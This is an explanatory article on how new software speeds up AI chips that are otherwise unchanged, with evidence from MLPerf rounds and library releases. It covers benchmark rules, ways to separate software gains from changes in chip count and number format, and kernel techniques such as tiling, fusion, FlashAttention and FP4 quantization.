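# Software-only speedups on fixed AI hardware: evidence from MLPerf rounds and library releases

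## AI chips, their software and the MLPerf tests

A software-only speedup is a gain in an AI system's speed that comes from new software alone, with the same chips, number of chips, task and required accuracy. Such gains are common because chip makers and outside programmers keep rewriting a chip's software for years after its release. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that Nvidia had raised its results by up to 1.6 times through software between the April and September 2026 rounds of MLPerf, the industry's main set of speed tests.

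Software-only speedups occur in both training and inference, the two jobs that AI chips do. Training sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, by running large amounts of text or other data through it. Inference, also called serving, uses the finished model to answer requests.

### From a line of code to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The text is represented as a grid with one row of numbers for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and each layer of the model multiplies this kind of grid by its own grid of weights. An accelerator is a chip designed to do this kind of work quickly. Most accelerators are GPUs, which developed from the graphics chips in gaming computers.

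In the model's code, a programmer writes the multiplication as one line for a framework such as PyTorch. The line names the two matrices but does not specify how to multiply them. The framework checks which chip holds the matrices and how many bits each number has, then calls a library for that chip, such as cuBLAS on Nvidia hardware or hipBLASLt on AMD's. The library contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator. The fastest kernel for a tall, thin matrix is usually a poor choice for a square one, so the library uses a rule of thumb to pick a kernel. The driver, the software that controls the chip for the operating system, then starts the chosen kernel.

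The kernel cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and spreads them over the chip's processors (an Nvidia H100 has 132). Each processor copies the strips of input it needs from the chip's main memory into its own small, fast memory. It then feeds them to circuits that only multiply small matrices, adds up the partial results and writes the finished tile back to main memory.

Kernels can also come from a compiler, which generates them from a stretch of model code and sometimes combines a multiplication and the operation after it into a single kernel. When a model is served to users, a serving engine such as vLLM or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM runs on top of these layers and decides which requests the chip should process together. The software stack is everything from the driver to the serving engine. Nvidia's stack is built on its CUDA platform and AMD's on ROCm.

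If the next release of the library brings a kernel whose tiles fit these matrices better, the multiplication takes less time, while the model code stays the same and the answer is the same up to rounding. This is the simplest kind of software-only speedup. Other updates change higher layers of the software, for example by making a compiler merge more operations or a serving engine group requests better. A single release often changes several layers at once.

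### Peak speed, memory and utilization

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the largest number of arithmetic operations per second that its specification allows. (A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part.) The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. Specification sheets often list twice the usable figure, which applies only if half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them, a condition few large models meet.

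Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations. For two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, that is 1.1 trillion operations, which take an H100 at least 1.1 milliseconds.

The chip also has to move numbers between main memory and the processors. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move this way per second, which is 3.35 terabytes on the standard H100. At two bytes per number, reading the two square matrices and writing the result takes about 0.12 milliseconds, far less time than the arithmetic. Processing a single token means multiplying one row of 8,192 numbers by the same matrix of weights. The arithmetic would then take about 0.14 microseconds, but the chip must still read the entire matrix, which takes 40 microseconds, almost 300 times as long.

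Training and reading a long prompt resemble the large case, while writing an answer for one user, token by token, resembles the small one. Serving engines therefore try to process many users' tokens together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. This difference between the two cases is also why two chips can rank differently in training and in serving.

Both limits depend on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number and how those bits are split between its size and its precision. BF16 has 16 bits, FP8 has eight and FP4 has four. Going from BF16 to FP8 halves the data to move and, on an H100, doubles the peak FLOP/s. Smaller formats also round more coarsely, and the rounding is severe in FP4 because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Programmers compensate with shared scale factors and by keeping sensitive parts of the model in larger formats.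 There is no settled recipe for FP4 yet. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf, noted that entrants in the June 2026 training round had used several, all of which had to reach the same accuracy threshold.

A speed figure is therefore hard to interpret without its number format. AMD, for example, advertised that its MI355X had 2.7 times the throughput of its older MI325X. The MI355X ran in FP4 and the MI325X in FP8, so the ratio reflects both a newer chip and a smaller format.

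Utilization is the useful model arithmetic done per second, divided by peak FLOP/s in the stated format. With invented round numbers:

400 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic ÷ 1,000 teraFLOP/s peak = 40% utilization.

If new software raises a chip's useful arithmetic from 400 to 500 teraFLOP/s, against a peak of 1,000, utilization rises from 40% to 50% and the job runs 1.25 times as fast. "Useful" excludes extra work such as recalculating a result that there was no room to store. Utilization also limits how much better kernels can help, since a chip at 50% can at most double its speed unless somebody changes the number format or reduces the arithmetic. Utilization is a less natural measure for serving, because a chip that generates answers as fast as its memory allows may still have very low utilization.

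### How MLPerf Training and MLPerf Inference work

MLPerf began in 2018. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run its tests on their own systems and submit the results to MLCommons, which publishes them in dated rounds.

MLPerf Training measures time to train, which is the number of minutes a system needs to bring a given model to a fixed quality target on a given dataset. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page lists the targets. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, ends when the model's prediction error on a set of government reports falls to 0.925. The tests cover only part of training because a full run of a large model takes weeks or months. MLCommons describes its test with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open OpenAI model, as "a representative sliver of end-to-end training".

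Training involves chance, so the same system takes a different amount of time on each run. Submitters repeat each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the others. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes over the data than the reference version needs with the same settings, MLCommons scales its time up to remove some of the effect of luck. MLCommons roughly estimates that results still vary by about 2.5% either way on image tests and 5% on the rest. A 4% improvement in a language-model result between rounds may therefore reflect no real change.

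Time to train measures the performance of a whole system and depends heavily on the number of chips. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that 256 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips completed the test with DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, in 16 minutes, while 1,024 took about four.

MLPerf Inference fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target, and for language models it measures throughput, usually in tokens per second. Three scenarios recur:

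- Offline: all requests are available from the start and there is no limit on response time.
- Server: requests arrive at random moments and the system must respond within a limit.
- Interactive: the same, with a stricter limit.

For Llama 2 70B, the server scenario allows two seconds before the first token and an average of 200 milliseconds for each token after it. The interactive scenario lowers these limits to 450 and 40 milliseconds. In both scenarios, 99% of requests must meet the limits.

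Strict latency limits reduce throughput because the system can't process requests in large batches. In the April 2026 round, NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, at about 2.49 million tokens per second in the offline test, 1.56 million in the server test and 0.25 million in the interactive test. These figures may come from systems of different sizes, so the limits probably don't account for all of the tenfold drop from offline to interactive. With GPT-OSS 120B, the server figure was slightly higher than the offline one.

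The first results from a newer suite, MLPerf Endpoints, came out in November 2026. According to Koparkar, the suite runs coding agents and office workflows and checks that the agents still complete their tasks.

### Divisions, categories and review

Each suite has a closed and an open division. In the closed division, submitters must use the same model as MLCommons' reference version and reach the same accuracy, but they may rewrite the software that runs the model. In the open division, they may also change or retrain the model. Only closed results are much use for measuring software gains, because an open entry may be faster just because its model requires less computation.

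MLPerf also has three availability categories. An "available" system contains only parts that customers can buy, or rent in the cloud. A "preview" system must qualify as available by the next round. The third category, for research, development and internal systems, covers everything else. In the August 2024 Inference round, AMD's MI300X accelerator counted as available and its forthcoming "Turin" processor as a preview (insideHPC, *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, 2024).

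Submitters review one another's entries before publication and can object to them. Each published row lists the submitter, the system, the number of chips and the main software, with a link to the code. MLCommons sometimes corrects or strikes out a result after publication, and it keeps a log of these changes. Companies also publish figures that have not been through this review. Alongside its official results for November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported faster reruns with newer software and marked them as unverified. Such a rerun is close to an ideal measurement of a software gain, but readers have to trust the company's figures.

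Participation is voluntary, so the record has gaps. Google entered its TPU v6e chip in Inference v5.0 but no TPU in v5.1, as taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

### Rounds and chips

Each suite now has about two rounds a year, with Inference results in spring and late summer and Training results in June and November.

| Rounds | Dates | Main language-model test |
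|---|---|---|
| Training v0.5, v0.6 | Dec 2018, Jul 2019 | Translation (GNMT, Transformer) |
| Training v0.7 | Jul 2020 | BERT |
| Training v1.0, v1.1 | Jun, Dec 2021 | BERT |
| Training v2.0, v2.1 | Jun, Nov 2022 | BERT |
| Training v3.0, v3.1 | Jun, Nov 2023 | GPT-3 175B |
| Training v4.0, v4.1 | Jun, Nov 2024 | GPT-3 175B; Llama 2 70B fine-tuning |
| Training v5.0, v5.1 | Jun, Nov 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B |
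| Training v6.0, v6.1 | Jun, Nov 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
| Inference v0.7 | Oct 2020 | BERT |
| Inference v1.0, v1.1 | Apr, Sep 2021 | BERT |
| Inference v2.0, v2.1 | Apr, Sep 2022 | BERT |
| Inference v3.0, v3.1 | Apr, Sep 2023 | BERT; GPT-J 6B from v3.1 |
| Inference v4.0, v4.1 | Mar, Aug 2024 | Llama 2 70B |
| Inference v5.0, v5.1 | Apr, Sep 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B; DeepSeek-R1 from v5.1 |
| Inference v6.0, v6.1 | Apr, Sep 2026 | DeepSeek-R1; GPT-OSS 120B |

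The number after a model's name is its count of weights in billions. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has about a third of a billion weights, far fewer than the others. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights.

MLCommons replaces tests as the field changes, and retiring a test ends its series of results. Llama 3.1 405B was still in Training v6.0, where NVIDIA completed it in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips, but it is not one of the seven tests in v6.1. Llama 2 70B has the longest recent series for serving. It was still the most popular Inference test in April 2026, two years after its introduction, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026).

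Most of the chips that recur in these results are Nvidia's: the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), the H200 (2024), which is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 (2024). The GB200 (2024) joins two GPUs of the B200's generation, Blackwell, to an Nvidia general-purpose processor, and the GB300 (2025) does the same with an improved GPU, Blackwell Ultra. Vera Rubin (2026) succeeds both. "NVL72" after a name means a rack in which 72 GPUs share very fast links. MLPerf counts each GPU as one chip.

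The date of Vera Rubin's first MLPerf result is slightly unclear. Nvidia said Vera Rubin debuted in November 2026, but HardverFokusz.hu lists a 72-chip result for it in the Inference round two months earlier.

AMD's chips are the MI300X (2023), the MI325X (2024) and the MI355X (2025), and Intel's is the Gaudi 2 (2022). A chip's first MLPerf result can come well after its release. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, and its first MLPerf result came in August 2024, so that score already includes about eight months of software work done after launch.

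## Separating software gains from other changes

A company's MLPerf results usually improve from one round to the next, but software is rarely the only thing that has changed. The later system may have more or newer chips, and MLCommons may have revised the test. Isolating a software-only speedup therefore requires two results with the same number and type of chips, the same test version and, for inference, the same scenario.

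Companies that advertise a comparison of MLPerf results must follow MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*. The results must be for the same test and scenario, from versions that MLCommons treats as compatible. Companies must also state any difference in division, availability category or chip count. They don't have to state a difference in number format, which can matter as much as any of the others.

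### A formula for comparing two results

One can write the ratio between the speeds of two systems as a product of five factors:

speed ratio = chip count × scaling efficiency × chip generation × number format × remaining software

Each factor is a ratio comparing the new system with the old one, so anything that stayed the same has a factor of 1. For training, the speed ratio is the old time divided by the new time. The last factor is the speed ratio divided by the product of the other four, so it also includes luck and any unrecorded differences between the machines.

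Scaling efficiency is the speedup from adding chips, divided by the factor by which their number increases. If twice as many chips finish a job 1.8 times as fast, it is 0.9. It is usually below 1 because the chips spend time exchanging results. Larger systems also tend to process more examples before each update of the weights, and the model may then need more passes over the data. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier. It needed about 64 passes to reach its target with about 4,000 images per update, but could need more than 80 with 16,000, which raised the total computation by 30%.

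Scaling losses can be large even when a company describes them as small. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports "near-linear" scaling on DeepSeek-V3 in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of submitters' statements from June 2026. Its training times were 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 GPUs, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192, so the first doubling of GPUs was 90% efficient and the second 76%.

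Nvidia's GPT-3 results from 2023 show why software gains need to be separated from changes in chip count. The company finished the test in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s in June and in 3.92 minutes on 10,752 in November. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Eos supercomputer can train a GPT-3.5 competitor in eight days* presented this 2.8-fold speedup from three times the chips as an efficiency of 93%. But the software had also improved between the two rounds. NVIDIA reports that a November run on 4,096 H100s was nearly 28% faster than the June record with only 14% more chips, a gain of about 12% per chip. From that run to the one on 10,752 chips, the chip count rose by a factor of 2.63 but speed by only about 2.2. The efficiency of that step was therefore about 83%, and the 93% figure is higher because it includes the software gain.

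The second column below uses the same method for Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in 2025. The scaling efficiency comes from Nvidia's finishing times of 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs and 18.79 minutes on 2,560. The best Blackwell result of the previous round used 2,496 GPUs.

| Factor | GPT-3 on H100s, June to November 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B on Blackwell, June to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 3.00 | 2.05 |
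| Scaling efficiency | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Chip generation | 1 | 1 |
| Number format | 1 (no change reported) | 1.42, together with remaining software |
| Remaining software | 1.12 | see above |
| Speed ratio | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The factors are not fully independent. New software may help a large system more than a small one, for example by reducing the time chips spend waiting for each other. In the November 2023 round, Nvidia's software gains on a recommendation test were largest on 128 H100s, at 57%, and smaller on 8 and 64. A software factor measured at one system size is therefore only a guide to the same update's effect at another.

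### Number formats in "software-only" claims

In the Llama example, NVIDIA credits the gain per GPU partly to NVFP4, its version of the four-bit format, and partly to general software improvements. The published times don't show how much came from each. AMD's accounts don't separate the effects of number format and software either. For the June 2026 training round, AMD listed its move from FP8 to MXFP4, another four-bit format, under "Software Improvements".

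The speedup from moving to FP4 can reasonably be called software-only, because the chips already had circuits for four-bit arithmetic and engineers had to write new kernels and find a training recipe that still reached the quality target. It is still worth separating from other software gains, because a customer whose model loses too much accuracy in FP4 gets only those other gains. Chip makers also can't repeat the step many times, since precision can't go much below four bits.

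Like AMD's comparison of the MI355X with the MI325X, two other vendor comparisons change both the chip and the number format. NVIDIA reports that 512 Blackwell GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 3.2 times as fast as 512 GPUs from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The Blackwell system used FP4 and the Hopper system used FP8. AMD's 3.5-times speedup for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B comes from comparing an MI300X using an eight-bit format with an MI355X using a four-bit format, a year apart. Both speedups also include the effect of software changes.

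### What the closed division fixes and what it leaves open

In the closed division of MLPerf Training, submitters must use a mathematically identical model, set its initial weights by the same method, update them with the prescribed optimizer, and go through the data in the prescribed way. In software, they can change the framework, the kernels and the number format.

Submitters may also adjust a short list of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. According to AMD, the Llama 3.1 8B test has three: the batch size (the number of examples per update), the learning rate (the size of each update) and the length of the warm-up period, when updates start small and grow. During the review, submitters may copy a competitor's hyperparameters and resubmit if they change nothing else. Mattson and colleagues report that this improved several entries in the first two rounds.

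The limits on hyperparameters matter because these settings can affect training time more than any kernel. In the open division of June 2026, the server maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. A shorter warm-up cut this to 158 minutes, and adding a smaller batch size cut it to 50. Together, the two changes made training more than nine times faster on the same machine, with no reported change to the chips or kernels. The original settings were evidently a poor fit for a single rack.

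Submitters can also choose the parallel layout, which is how the model and data are split among the chips. In 2023 Nvidia spread each image in a medical imaging test over eight H100s instead of four, which raised throughput by just over 6%. For the GB200, Nvidia changed the order in which its training library assigns different kinds of splitting to the GPUs, to suit the system's larger group of closely linked chips. These changes count as software, but their benefit depends on the links between the chips, so it may not carry over to another machine with the same GPUs.

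The inference rules that MLPerf (2019) drew up before the first round already allowed many changes. Submitters could merge operations, vary the batch size during a run, use approximations and pick a different number format for each operation. They could not retrain the model, remove non-zero weights, store answers for reuse or write software that recognizes the test. At the time, every permitted number format used at least eight bits. MLCommons has since added formats to the list, so part of the progress in inference results comes from formats that the first submitters could not have used.

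Power settings and the host machine (the general-purpose computer that feeds the accelerators) can also differ between entries. The messaging guidelines give a hypothetical example in which two companies enter the same accelerator at 250 and 150 watts and get different scores. In practice, KRAI, a British benchmarking firm, ran the Llama 2 70B fine-tuning test on Nvidia's GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Nvidia processor. The test took 30–35% longer than on the same number of H200s. KRAI observed a power draw of about 510 watts for the GH200 and 700 for the H200, and considers this the main reason for the gap. That is plausible, although KRAI had also adapted Nvidia's code to run on a different cluster system.

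### Chance, per-chip figures and changes of submitter

Training times vary by chance because the initial weights and the order of the data are partly random, and because the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the rounding. For the first rounds, Mattson and colleagues required five runs for image tests, enough to keep 90% of entries from the same system within 5%. Other tests required ten runs, with a margin of 10%.

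Large models are too expensive to train that many times. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* gives a minimum of three runs for the large-language-model test. Submitters drop the fastest and slowest runs, so with three runs the average is the time of the one that remains.

A comparison of two results includes the error in both. If each is uncertain by 5%, as MLCommons roughly estimates for language models, their ratio is uncertain by about 7%, or by 10% if the errors are in opposite directions. Nvidia reported a gain of about 10% for GPT-3 on unchanged numbers of H100s. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the gain appeared on both 512 and 768 chips, and the 4,096-chip run also showed an improvement. A single pair of runs would have been weak evidence for a gain of that size.

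When chip counts differ, companies often divide a system's throughput by its number of chips. The result is not an official MLPerf metric, as NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* and CoreWeave acknowledge in footnotes. MLPerf measures whole systems, and Google's *TPU v4* (2023) points out that the rules don't require them to be equal in size, cost or power.

Dividing by chip count made more sense for early inference tests. David Kanter, then co-chair of MLPerf's inference group, argued in HPCwire's *MLPerf Releases First Inference Benchmark Results; Nvidia Touts Its Showing* (2019) that accelerators work in parallel, so the speed per chip should be about the same with one chip or twenty. This is a good approximation when every chip holds its own copy of the model. It is less accurate for a large model split across many chips, because the chips must exchange data for every token. In training, speed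 per chip depends heavily on system size. Each of CoreWeave's GPUs did 69% as much work per minute in the 8,192-GPU run as in the 2,048-GPU run.

A change of submitter adds another uncertainty. Nvidia attributes a 2.7-fold gain in GB300 serving to software alone, but notes that its partner Nebius achieved the later result, while Nvidia had submitted the earlier one itself. Both companies used the same type of rack, and the earlier entry already ran in NVFP4, so a new chip or a move to four-bit precision can't explain the gain. But Nebius may have had a different host setup, or found settings that would also have sped up the older software.

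How much the submitter matters probably depends on how closely the companies work together. In June 2026, AMD's partners came within 6% of its own results on two language-model tests. Nvidia usually does much of the work behind its partners' entries, according to ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Training v5.0 is Out*. This cooperation makes results from different submitters easier to compare, but a partner's result is then not a fully independent check.

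### The first measurement, 2018–2019

Mattson and colleagues made an early attempt to isolate software progress by comparing the first two training rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, which were about six months apart and used unchanged hardware. To keep system size constant, they took the fastest 16-chip entry on each of five tests. The v0.6 entries were 1.3 times as fast on average.

This figure probably understates the progress in one respect, because MLPerf had raised three of the five quality targets. The required accuracy for ResNet-50 rose from 74.9% to 75.9%, and the target for the GNMT translation model rose from 21.8 to 24 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The targets for a second translation model and one of the two object-detection models did not change.

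Other changes raised the measured speedup. The new rules allowed LARS, an optimizer that helps ResNet-50 learn from very large batches, and MLPerf had improved the design of the GNMT model. The authors acknowledge that rule changes and better benchmark code explain some of the gain, but believe that much of it came from improvements to the underlying software that ordinary users also received. They don't quantify that share. The 1.3 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much faster a small system became in half a year, but how much of that was due to software is uncertain.

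They also counted the chips in the fastest system of any size for each test. The number rose 5.5 times between the rounds, which the text describes as the average increase and the chart's caption as the maximum. Software that coordinates more chips was one reason, but LARS may also have contributed, because it helps most with the large batches that big systems use. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) says that MLPerf had also expanded the rules to let larger systems take part. These changes affect the 16-chip comparison much less.

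### Two H100 systems in the same round

Two large systems in the November 2023 round provide a control because both ran the GPT-3 test on 10,752 H100s. Nvidia's Eos supercomputer took 3.92 minutes and a Microsoft Azure system took 4.01, a difference of about 2%.

The Nvidia and Azure runs differed mainly in that Nvidia ran its software directly on the hardware, while Azure used 1,344 virtual machines with eight GPUs each. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that lets a cloud company divide up its hardware, and the extra layer can slow a program down. Here any slowdown was too small to distinguish from chance. Microsoft Azure's *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* reports similar results for inference with GPT-J, a smaller language model, where Azure's H100 virtual machines ran at 0.99 to 1.05 times the speed of systems without virtual machines.

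A switch between two well-run systems of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 20% or more between rounds. The control doesn't measure the effect of a less experienced team setting up the software, because Nvidia worked with Microsoft on the Azure entry and both systems used the same Nvidia networking technology.

### A checklist for claimed speedups

- Check that both results come from the same chip at the same power setting. If the chip counts differ, look for another pair with equal counts before relying on a per-chip figure.
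- Compare the test version, quality target, division and scenario, and find out whether MLCommons reviewed both results.
- Look up the number format of each run. If it changed, treat the gain as format and software combined.
- See who submitted each result. If the submitter changed, look for other entries with the same chip in the later round.
- For language-model training, don't rely on a gain below about 10% unless it appears at several system sizes.
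- Find out how long the chip had been on sale at the time of the older result, since immature software makes a slow baseline.

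## Faster kernels and smaller number formats

New software can make an unchanged chip calculate faster in two main ways. Better kernels bring the chip closer to its peak speed, and smaller number formats raise that peak. The speedup of a whole job from either change depends on how much of the running time the improved operations take.

### The roofline bound

The roofline model gives the shortest time in which a chip can carry out an operation:

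time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The bound uses the larger of the two terms, not their sum, because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, the two terms are equal at about 295 operations per byte.

The table shows the bound for an H100 multiplying a batch of tokens, each a row of 8,192 numbers, by an 8,192 × 8,192 grid of weights in BF16.

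| Tokens in the batch | Arithmetic | Data movement | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9 microseconds | 41 microseconds | Memory |
| 1,024 | 139 microseconds | 50 microseconds | Arithmetic |

The limit switches from memory to arithmetic at about 320 tokens. Below that, faster arithmetic would not help, and only moving less data can lower the bound.

Peak FLOP/s also depends on clock frequency, which software can affect. In June 2024, NVIDIA used a software setting to shift power from the H100's cache to its processors. The chips then ran at a higher frequency within the same power limit, and GPT-3 training on 512 of them became 4% faster.

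### Tiling a matrix multiplication

The data-movement figures above assume that each number crosses between main memory and the processors only once. A careless kernel moves far more data. If it multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices and calculates each number of the result separately, it reads a full row and a full column every time. These reads total 2.2 terabytes and take an H100 about 660 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 1.1 milliseconds.

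Tiling, which splits the result among the chip's processors, avoids most of these reads. With 128 × 128 tiles, each processor keeps 16,384 running sums at a time. It loads narrow slices of the rows and columns those sums depend on, and fetches the next slices while it multiplies the current ones.

Each number the processor loads now contributes to 128 sums instead of one, so the traffic falls 128-fold, to 17 gigabytes. Reading that much from main memory would still take 5 milliseconds. But neighboring tiles use many of the same rows and columns, and the H100's processors share a 50-megabyte cache that delivers about 12 terabytes per second. A good kernel therefore orders the tiles so that most reads come from the cache.

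Larger tiles would reduce the traffic further, but they take up more of the processor's limited storage. Dao (2023) notes in *FlashAttention-2* that beyond a certain tile size, a kernel slows down significantly or can't run at all. The best size differs between chips and matrix shapes, which is one reason libraries keep improving after a chip's release. Well-tuned kernels for large matrix multiplications already reach 80–90% of peak, so the operations around them often have more room for improvement.

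### Fusing operations

Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results stay on the chip. After a matrix multiplication, for example, a model often applies a simple function such as GELU to every number in the result. For an 8,192 × 8,192 result, a separate kernel would move 268 megabytes to and from main memory, which takes at least 80 microseconds, and do hardly any arithmetic. A fused kernel applies the function to each tile of the result before writing it out, which saves up to 7% of the combined time of the two operations.

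NVIDIA added this fusion for the H100 to its cuBLAS library for the June 2023 training round, along with a better rule for choosing kernels. Together, the two changes made BERT training 5% faster.

Fusion can bring much larger gains when combined with CUDA Graphs, which let the host processor launch many kernels with one command. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that new fusions and CUDA Graphs together sped up DeepSeek-V3 training by more than 8% and GPT-OSS 20B training by 93%. It didn't say how much came from fusion alone. GPT-OSS 20B probably gained more because it is smaller. A small model's kernels finish quickly, so launch delays and main memory accesses take up more of its running time.

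### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on information from other tokens. For every token, the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each a row of *d* numbers (often 128). Stacking these rows gives the matrices Q, K and V. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, attention is then:

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

S contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output O is the weighted average of the values.

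With 8,192 tokens, S and P each contain 67 million numbers, while Q, K, V and O contain only about one million each. A standard implementation writes S to main memory and reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads it back to multiply it by V. These transfers take at least 160 microseconds on an H100, while the matrix arithmetic takes only 35.

Tri Dao and colleagues removed this traffic in *FlashAttention* (2022), which fuses all the steps into one kernel and never stores S or P in main memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, and a kernel that works block by block doesn't have that sum until the end. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (*m*), the sum of exponentials (*ℓ*) and an unfinished output (*O*). For each new block with scores *s* and values *V*, it updates them as follows:

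- *m*′ = max(*m*, largest *s*)
- *ℓ*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) × *ℓ* + sum of e^(*s* − *m*′)
- *O*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) × *O* + e^(*s* − *m*′) × *V*

After the last block, the kernel divides *O* by *ℓ*. Suppose a query has two scores, 2 and 5, in separate blocks. After the first block, *m* = 2, *ℓ* = 1 and *O* is the first value. The second block raises *m* to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old *ℓ* and *O* by e⁻³, or about 0.05, before adding the new terms. The final weights are 0.047 and 0.953, the same as an ordinary softmax gives.

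Training needs S and P a second time, to work out how to change the weights. FlashAttention recalculates them block by block instead of storing them. This adds arithmetic but saves time because the kernel moves much less data. According to Dao, the first version was 2–4 times as fast as optimized implementations of standard attention.

Later versions raised utilization or adapted the method to new chips. The figures below cover only the attention kernel, and those for versions 3 and 4 are best cases.

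| Version | Chip | Number format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 16-bit | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 16-bit | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | FP16 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | BF16 | up to 71% |

FlashAttention-2 runs about twice as fast as the first version on the same A100, through software changes alone. Dao split long texts across more of the chip's processors and rearranged the work within each processor so that its groups of threads no longer had to exchange partial results. He also removed some of the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications, which takes an A100 up to 16 times as long per operation as the arithmetic inside them.

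On the newer H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the chip's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to version 2 not using the chip's new instructions and partly to the order in which it did the work. The H100 has separate circuits for exponentials, which softmax requires, and in a typical case these take half as long as the matrix circuits. Version 3 keeps both busy by having one group of threads calculate a softmax while another multiplies matrices. In one test, this scheduling alone raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 teraFLOP/s.

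Version 3 does not run on the B200, whose matrix instructions are different. The B200 also has a different bottleneck, as Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, show by adding more terms to the roofline calculation. For a 128 × 128 block of scores with *d* = 128, one processor needs:

- 4 × 128³ operations ÷ 8,192 per clock cycle = 1,024 cycles for the two matrix multiplications
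- 128² exponentials ÷ 16 per clock cycle = 1,024 cycles for the softmax

The multiplications would take 2,048 cycles on the H100, so doubling the speed of the matrix circuits has made the exponentials as much of a bottleneck as the multiplications. Version 4 therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic circuits. In 32-bit precision the polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the dedicated circuits, but rounding to BF16 hides almost all of the difference. Version 4 also skips the rescaling of *O* when the largest score has risen only slightly, and corrects for this at the end.

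The resulting kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. But cuDNN's developers then adopted many of the same techniques, and Zadouri and colleagues report that newer releases perform about as well.

In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) measured an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention version 4 on a B200, but their kernel was 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention. Language models use this kind of attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier ones.

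### How FP8 and FP4 raise the peak

A smaller number format lowers both terms of the roofline bound. According to NVIDIA, FP4 has twice the peak throughput of FP8 on Blackwell chips and three times as much on Blackwell Ultra.

Measured gains from smaller number formats are usually less than the increase in peak throughput because some of the work stays in larger formats. The H100's peak doubles from FP16 to FP8, but FlashAttention-3 sped up by a factor of only 1.6, from 740 to nearly 1,200 teraFLOP/s. The softmax exponentials take just as long with either format.

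A smaller number format speeds up arithmetic only if the chip has circuits for it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, says that FlashAttention-3's FP8 speedup is unavailable on chips of the A100's generation or older. Software on these chips can still store weights in eight bits and convert them before multiplying, which helps when memory is the limit but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

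A chip that supports a smaller number format still needs kernels written to use it. The H100's FP8 matrix instruction accepts only one of the two data layouts that its 16-bit instruction allows, so Shah and colleagues had to rearrange data inside the attention kernel. Nvidia's chips have supported FP8 since 2022, but its MLPerf entries for training language models from scratch used BF16 for the matrix multiplications in attention until November 2025.

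### Protecting accuracy

FP4's positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To fit real data into this range, software groups the numbers into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. For example, suppose a block contains 0.3, −0.75, 1.5 and 0.1. Dividing by a scale factor of 0.25 gives 1.2, −3, 6 and 0.4, which round to 1, −3, 6 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 0.25 gives 0.25, −0.75, 1.5 and 0.125, which are fairly close to the originals.

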